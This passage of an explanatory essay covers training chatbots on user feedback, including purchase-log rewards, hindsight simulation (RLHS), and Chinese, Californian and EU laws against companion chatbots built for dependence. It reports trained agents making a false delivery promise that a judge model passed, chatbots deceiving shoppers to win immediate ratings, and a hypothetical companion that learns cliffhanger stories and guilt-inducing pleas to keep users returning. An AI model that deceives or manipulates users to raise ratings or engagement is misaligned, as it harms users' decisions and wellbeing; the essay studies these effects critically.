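More recent methods skip the rewrite. In one, described in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), the model calculates the probability of each word in its original reply with and without the user's next message in view. In the paper's example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a longer answer, and writes "I said YES or NO only." If an explanatory word had a probability of 50% without the complaint and 5% with it, training makes that word less likely. Training hardly changes the probability of words that the complaint does not affect.

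Precise criticism seems to work well in this kind of training. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, gave a model a critique of each step in its reasoning and found that it scored 16 points higher than one trained only on whether its answers were right. But the critiques came from another model, and users rarely go through an answer step by step.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, combined criticism and purchases as feedback. Their data came from Jingyan, a shopping assistant in use on the Chinese retail site JD.com. They call purchases explicit feedback, but purchases are implicit in the sense used here, since customers buy things to have them, not to rate the assistant.

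They first trained a version of Qwen3-8B on about 6,300 conversations that had ended in a purchase. The agent ranks the available products, and its reward depends on the position of the one the customer bought:

$$r=\frac{1}{\log_2(\text{position}+1)}$$

First place earns a reward of 1, second place 0.63 and tenth place 0.29. Because the log is fixed, the agent cannot increase this reward by persuading a customer to buy something. But customers bought from what the old assistant had shown them, so the new agent may partly learn to repeat the old one's choices.

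In the second stage, a copy of the model receives the customer's next message and an explanation of what went wrong. It scores each word of the assistant's new reply, and training moves the assistant's word probabilities towards the copy's. Customers explicitly criticised the assistant in only 8% of the 8,249 training and test examples. In 66%, they added a detail that, according to a language model, the assistant should have guessed. Most of the rest were rejections without a reason, which could include silence. The researchers treat one customer who neither replied nor bought anything as having completely rejected the recommendation, though that person may just have been interrupted.

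After purchase training, the agent ranked the purchased product first in 41% of cases, up from 27%, and the second stage raised this to 42%. The share of replies that addressed the customer's concern rose from 54% to 57% and then to 60%. For explicit criticism, results improved from 34 of 65 test cases with the original model to 37, which could easily be chance.

These results come from old logs, not live customers, and a language model judged whether each reply dealt with the customer's concern. In one published example, a customer wanted men's outfits that could arrive the same day, and the old assistant listed sets marked for next-day delivery. The trained agent offered some of the same brands and assured the customer that they supported 30-minute delivery, and the judge passed the reply. Nothing in the example confirms that the clothes could arrive that day, so the judge may have rewarded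 a false promise.

### Rating advice after the outcome

A customer might well have rewarded the same promise, at least until the evening. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain why. When people rate advice before they know the outcome, they rate the outcome they expect, and the advice itself shapes that expectation. In simplified notation, the two kinds of rating measure

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\,[U(s)]\qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

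*U* measures how good a situation *s* is for the user. In the first formula, *b* is what the user believes about the situation after talking to the chatbot, and in the second, *P* is a prediction made without reading the conversation. A chatbot can raise the first value by making the user more hopeful, but it can raise the second only by leading the user to a better decision.

A customer wants a waterproof jacket, which would be worth £100 to her. A jacket that leaks would be worth £20. The shop has a £60 jacket that leaks and a £90 jacket that does not. One reply falsely says the £60 jacket is waterproof, and the other correctly says only the £90 one is. She believes whichever reply she gets and buys the jacket it calls waterproof.

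| Reply | Gain she expects | Rating at the checkout | Actual gain | Rating after the first storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | £40 | 5 | −£40 | 1 |
| Honest | £10 | 4 | £10 | 4 |

A training pair made at the checkout would mark the false reply as better than the honest one, and a pair made after the storm would reverse that order. If the reward were the rating divided by five, β were 0.5, and both replies started out equally likely, training on the checkout ratings would raise the false reply's share to 60%. Training on the later ratings instead would lower it to 23%.

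Waiting for real customers to discover in a storm that their jackets leak is slow and unfair to them. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcome, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A language model plays a customer who visits two shops, talks to each shop's chatbot and decides what to buy. The model is then told whether the purchase has the feature the customer needed, and only then picks the shop that served the customer better.

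They score each decision by a measure of true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. For a suitable product, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. With immediate judgments, a version of Llama 2 reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight, the average rating was 0.41 and the utility was 0.18, only slightly above what customers would have scored by buying nothing.

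### What real shoppers thought

The researchers then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two versions of Llama 3. Each person received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They asked the chatbot about three products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return their purchase.

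| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that recorded only the first rating would have shown almost no difference between the two chatbots, although one of them left most people with regrets. The result also suggests that a company can offer an honest chatbot without losing much approval, even at first.

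The study had no group with an untrained chatbot, so it does not show how much of the gap came from immediate judgments making one chatbot worse and how much from hindsight making the other better. Participants were shopping for products they did not need, with none of their own money at stake. A real customer who had paid $1,000 for the wrong television would probably give a lower second rating.

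### What a later judgment can miss

People can regret a choice only if they find out what was wrong with it. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentions only the $950 one. The customer buys it, finds that the racks adjust, and has no reason to complain, unaware that the other model would have saved $180. The researchers also tried giving the simulated customer complete information about every product, which would expose the omission, but real customers seldom have that.

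Hindsight therefore corrects a false belief only when events contradict it, which never happens to the man who takes antibiotics for colds. A simulation could show him that he would have recovered just as quickly without them.

A judgment can also come too soon. If a day's benefit lies between *r*_min and *r*_max, and each day counts γ times as much as the one before, Liang and colleagues prove that comparing two outcomes after *N* days misstates the difference by at most

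$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With daily benefits between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the largest possible total is 100. The error can be as large as 73 after a month and about 9 after eight months, which is when the rude resignation letter caused trouble. Few users would answer a survey about a letter from eight months ago, and those who did might be the ones with a grievance.

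A simulation can show an outcome eight months ahead without the wait, but only if someone knows what would happen. In the shopping experiments, a table of product features showed whether a television had 8K resolution, but there is no such table for a quarrel between sisters. Liang and colleagues point out that errors in the simulation do not depend on the chatbot's reply, so the chatbot has no incentive to create them. The errors can still distort what it learns. If the simulator overestimates how good people feel after a break-up, the chatbot will learn to recommend break-ups.

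The hardest case is a user whom the system has already changed. Liang and colleagues' formulas allow the user's beliefs to change but treat preferences as fixed, whereas in Carroll and colleagues' theory the system can change preferences too. After a year of having her messages drafted, the woman may sincerely say she is glad for the help, and a simulated version of her would probably say the same. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that users' approval of potentially disempowering conversations with Claude could reflect a robust desire to defer. A later rating would not show whether the woman had that desire before she started using the chatbot. A developer could learn more by asking new users how much help they want, asking again after a year, and comparing their answers with those of people who had used a version that helped them write their own messages.

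## Laws against designing chatbots for dependence

OpenAI chose to test ChatGPT for emotional reliance, and Meta was free to train its characters for engagement. Two recent laws limit what companies may do. China's interim measures on human-like AI interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, forbid providers from making users' dependence a goal. California's SB 243, which the governor signed on 13 October 2025, mainly requires warnings and precautions against suicide.

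### Dependence as a forbidden goal

Five Chinese government agencies published the measures on 10 April 2026. The measures apply to AI services that imitate a person's character, thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they involve such interaction. A chatbot like GPT-4o, which some people used for work and others as a friend, could therefore be hard to classify.

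Two articles in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, deal directly with dependence. Article 8 forbids providers from catering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction and damaging their real relationships. Article 10 forbids providers from making it a "service goal" to replace social contact, control users' psychology, or induce addiction or dependence.

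Neither article mentions training rewards. Article 10 could cover them, because it applies throughout the life of a service and a reward is the goal a model is trained toward. But the final wording puts less emphasis on design than the draft did. The draft, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), used the term "design goals" and listed design as the first stage at which providers had to set safety requirements. The final list starts with deployment. A provider could therefore argue that the ban covers how a service operates but not how its developers trained the model.

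That argument has weaknesses. Article 11 regulates the data that providers use for pre-training and fine-tuning, so the measures also apply before deployment. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by an international law firm, describes Article 10 as a ban on designing services to induce addiction.

The agencies changed several other rules between the draft and the final version:

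| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long use | After two hours, remind the user to pause | Every two hours, remind the user to watch the time |
| Leaving | Companionship services may not obstruct it | No covered service may obstruct it, including by prolonging the conversation |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for any interaction data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
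| Minors | Emotional companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

The strengthened exit rule requires the provider to stop promptly when a user asks to leave by button, spoken command or keyword. A companion that responds with a guilt-inducing plea, like those in De Freitas's study, would break this rule whether or not anyone intended it. The two-hour reminder applies to all users, although Latham & Watkins' summary ties it to those who show signs of dependence.

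The consent rule became weaker. A thumbs-up on a recipe or a record that a user returned is unlikely to count as sensitive, so a provider can probably train on it without separate consent, though a conversation about depression probably would count. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, an analysis for the law firm Han Kun, expect that companies which train on conversations unless users opt out may have to change their practice. If providers respond by leaving sensitive conversations out of training, the chatbot will learn less from vulnerable people but will still talk to them using what it learned from other users.

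The draft also required providers to assess how dependent each user had become. The final text drops that explicit duty. It requires providers to be able to warn of excessive dependence, and to remind users that they are talking to an AI when the provider notices signs of it. Companies that look harder for dependence will therefore have to act more often.

### Closed companions

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed the features for creating custom characters from their main chatbot apps, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao. IBTimes UK's *'He Really Is Like My Family, Like My Lover'* reports that users had made more than eight million characters on Doubao alone, and that the games company NetEase planned to close its companion app, Miaoshi.

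The measures do not ban companions for adults, so ByteDance and Alibaba went further than required when they ended their human-like agent features. Yicai's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* reports that the companies cited uncertainty about the new rules. Removing a feature is much faster than retraining a model and persuading a regulator that the new version does not encourage dependence.

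It is unclear whether the closures reduced dependence. ByteDance's notice directed Doubao's users to a separate companion app, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*, so some of them may have moved there. Others lost a companion ten days after the closures were announced, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. One user, Li, told Fortune (2026) that it was like being "forced to be separated by our parents". The measures require providers to give notice before ending a service but set no minimum period.

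### California's companion chatbot law

SB 243 passed the Assembly 59 to 1 and the Senate 33 to 3, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship over several interactions.

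The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how a company markets it, so a general assistant that remembers its users might qualify. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, business operations, research or technical help, and video game characters that discuss only the game. It also excludes stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor produce replies likely to stir emotion. That exclusion probably wouldn't cover a talking robot made to befriend children.

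Operators have these duties:

- If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is not one.
- The operator must have, and publish, a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and refer users at risk to crisis services.
- For users it knows to be minors, it must disclose that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.
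- It must warn that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors.
- From July 2027, it must report each year on its suicide protocols and the number of crisis referrals.

A person who suffers injury in fact from a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Suppose an operator knows that a user is 15 and never reminds her to take a break. If she can show that this injured her, she can sue even if her financial loss is small. A 30-year-old who spends his evenings on the same chatbot has no such claim, because the law does not require break reminders for adults or prohibit encouraging dependence.

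An earlier draft of the bill addressed rewards given to users at unpredictable intervals, the pattern that makes slot machines hard to leave. "Reward" there meant something the user receives, not the number a model receives in training. For example, a companion chatbot might send an affectionate voice message on some evenings and not others, so that the user keeps checking. The provision would have covered this behaviour whether a designer planned it or the chatbot learned it from users' reactions. The legislature dropped the provision before the bill became law, and the enacted law does not restrict the behaviour.

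The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), an analysis prepared for lawmakers, describes the bill's purpose as addressing "emotional manipulation risks", particularly in responses to suicidal thoughts. The duties in the enacted law address suicide much more than manipulation in general.

### A companion trained on next-day return

Suppose a developer offers the same companion app in China and California and trains its chatbot on whether each user comes back the next day. Users return 60% of the time after a plain goodnight, and 67% of the time after the chatbot starts a story and promises to finish it tomorrow. If the two endings are equally likely at first and β is 0.05, training raises the share of unfinished stories to about 80%, even though nobody at the company asked for them.

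In China, the deciding question in the case under Article 10 would be whether next-day return amounts to dependence. The developer could say that its goal was satisfaction. Article 8 does not require proof of a goal, but on its most natural reading it applies only if excessive catering, induced dependence and damaged relationships are all present. The English version of Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) instead joins these elements with "or". If that reading were right, the authorities would need to prove much less.

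Time limits would not help, because a user who spends ten minutes with the chatbot every night never reaches the two-hour reminder. The exit rule would apply only if the chatbot began its story after the user asked to leave.

In California, the developer could comply with SB 243 without changing the reward. The table compares this option with some others.

| Conduct | China's measures | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
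| Train on next-day return | Forbidden if it makes dependence a service goal | No rule |
| Train on conversations about a user's illness | Needs separate consent | No rule |
| Plead with a user who has asked to leave | Forbidden | No rule |
| Let an adult chat for four hours | Reminder every two hours | No reminder required |
| Offer a virtual partner to a 15-year-old | Forbidden | Allowed with disclosure, break reminders and limits on sexual content, if the operator knows the user's age |

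SB 243 therefore covers only visible features of the product. China's measures regulate the chatbot's behaviour and some of its training data. They may also apply to the reward used to train it, if the authorities can find out what it was.

### Proving what a model was optimised for

A regulator could find the unfinished stories in conversation logs but couldn't tell from them why the chatbot tells such stories. It might have learned to do so from novels. To show that training on return visits was the cause, the regulator would need the definition of the reward, its weight against other rewards, and the strength of the KL penalty. The regulator would also need the rule that turned users' behaviour into labels, because a score the company calls "satisfaction" may record only whether people came back.

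Those records could still miss optimisation outside training. A company could test several versions on users, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and release the one users return to most, without using retention as a training reward. A regulator would therefore also need the list of candidate versions, their A/B test results, and the reasons for choosing one. A rule against training on usage data also would not have covered Meta's main reward model, which learned from annotators.

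Access to the reward model would allow a more direct test. The regulator could write several hundred pairs of replies, identical except that one lets the user go and the other gives a reason to come back tomorrow, and see which kind the model scores higher. This could reveal a bias that the developer had not noticed, like the Meta heart model's bias toward goodbyes. The test would not prove that anyone intended the bias or that it harmed users.

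China's authorities have some power to obtain such records. Providers must set up systems for auditing their algorithms, file details of the algorithms with the regulator, and cooperate with inspections. They must also submit a safety assessment when they launch a service, change it substantially, or reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers training data and how long people use the service, but the measures do not specifically require a description of the reward. The draft would have required each assessment to report on compliance with most of its rules, including the ban on dependence as a design goal, but the final list omits this. Providers must keep network logs, but the measures do not require them to keep reward definitions or discarded versions of a model.

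The annual reports required by California's SB 243 would not reveal a chatbot's training reward, because the law limits them to information about suicide prevention. A plaintiff who sued over a missing reminder could demand documents relevant to that claim, but those might not include the training reward. SB 243 leaves other legal claims open, and some directly concern design.

### Allegations, inquiries and the European ban

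According to the law firm ZwillGen, plaintiffs in several American lawsuits allege that chatbots fostered dependency, contributed to suicides or put engagement ahead of safety. Proving these allegations would require evidence about both the chatbot's design and its effect on a particular person.

An early ruling in a Florida case about the companion service Character.AI makes such claims easier to bring. The federal court declined to accept that the First Amendment automatically protects a language model's output. 段 and colleagues report that it was also willing to consider the app under product liability law where the complaint concerned defects in design, not the ideas in the chatbot's replies. The court was deciding whether the case could continue, so it did not find that the design was defective or had caused harm.

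A training reward fits this idea of a design defect well, because the developer chooses it before the chatbot ever talks to the plaintiff. The plaintiff could argue that a safer alternative existed, such as a reward that also accounted for whether users regretted the time they spent chatting. But the developer could reply that nobody knows whether that alternative would have prevented the injury.

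The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm. The orders are not findings that the companies broke the law. The commission can demand such information without first accusing a company of anything, which makes such orders a promising way to obtain internal records.

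Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the objective or only the effect, so a regulator may not have to prove that the developer wanted it. But if a chatbot learned a technique from rewards, it is open to dispute whether the technique was used "purposefully". The regulator would also have to show that the technique impaired people's ability to make an informed decision. A false claim that the chatbot will suffer if the user leaves might meet that standard, but an unfinished bedtime story might not.

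The Act separately requires that users be told a chatbot is not human. This duty applies from 2 August 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, but it does not regulate the reward used in training. Disclosure alone may also do little to reduce dependence, since an AI label did not weaken the effect of sycophantic advice in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

### Objections from companies and defenders of free speech

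Companies object that the rules are too vague to follow. Before the governor signed SB 243, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that the bill's definition might cover ordinary website chatbots and virtual assistants. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) raised a similar question about China's draft, which could have applied only to companions or to nearly every chatbot. The final Chinese rules partly address this by covering only services that involve continuing emotional interaction and by naming exempt services, much as SB 243 excludes customer service bots. But 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, still think the definitions need improvement and the position of the regulated companies is unclear. The closures of July 2026 support this view, since companies would have had less reason to withdraw features from adults if they had known what the rules permitted.

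Some companies also warn that rigid rules will hinder innovation. Chen Liang, a law dean quoted by Economic Information Daily, replies that the measures will push companies to compete on something healthier than excessive engagement. That would be welcome, but it depends on the authorities distinguishing useful companionship from dependence, because otherwise the cautious choice for a company is to offer neither.

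The free-speech objection is more serious for some provisions than others. China's Article 8 forbids excessive flattery in the same list as content contrary to "socialist core values", and Article 11 applies those values to training data. A provider that trains its chatbot to satisfy this list will also train it to avoid political subjects. Even without political censorship, officials who decide when a chatbot is too agreeable are deciding what it may say. A person may also want a companion that always takes their side.

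A legislature could answer much of this objection by regulating what developers do instead of what chatbots say. It could require developers to keep records of their reward definitions and test results, or to measure users' wellbeing whenever they optimise for return visits. Neither rule would forbid any particular reply. Developers could still object that choosing what to train a chatbot for is a form of expression, as it is when an editor chooses stories that will keep readers. The comparison is weaker for the companion in the example, because nobody at the company chose the unfinished stories or knew that they earned more reward.
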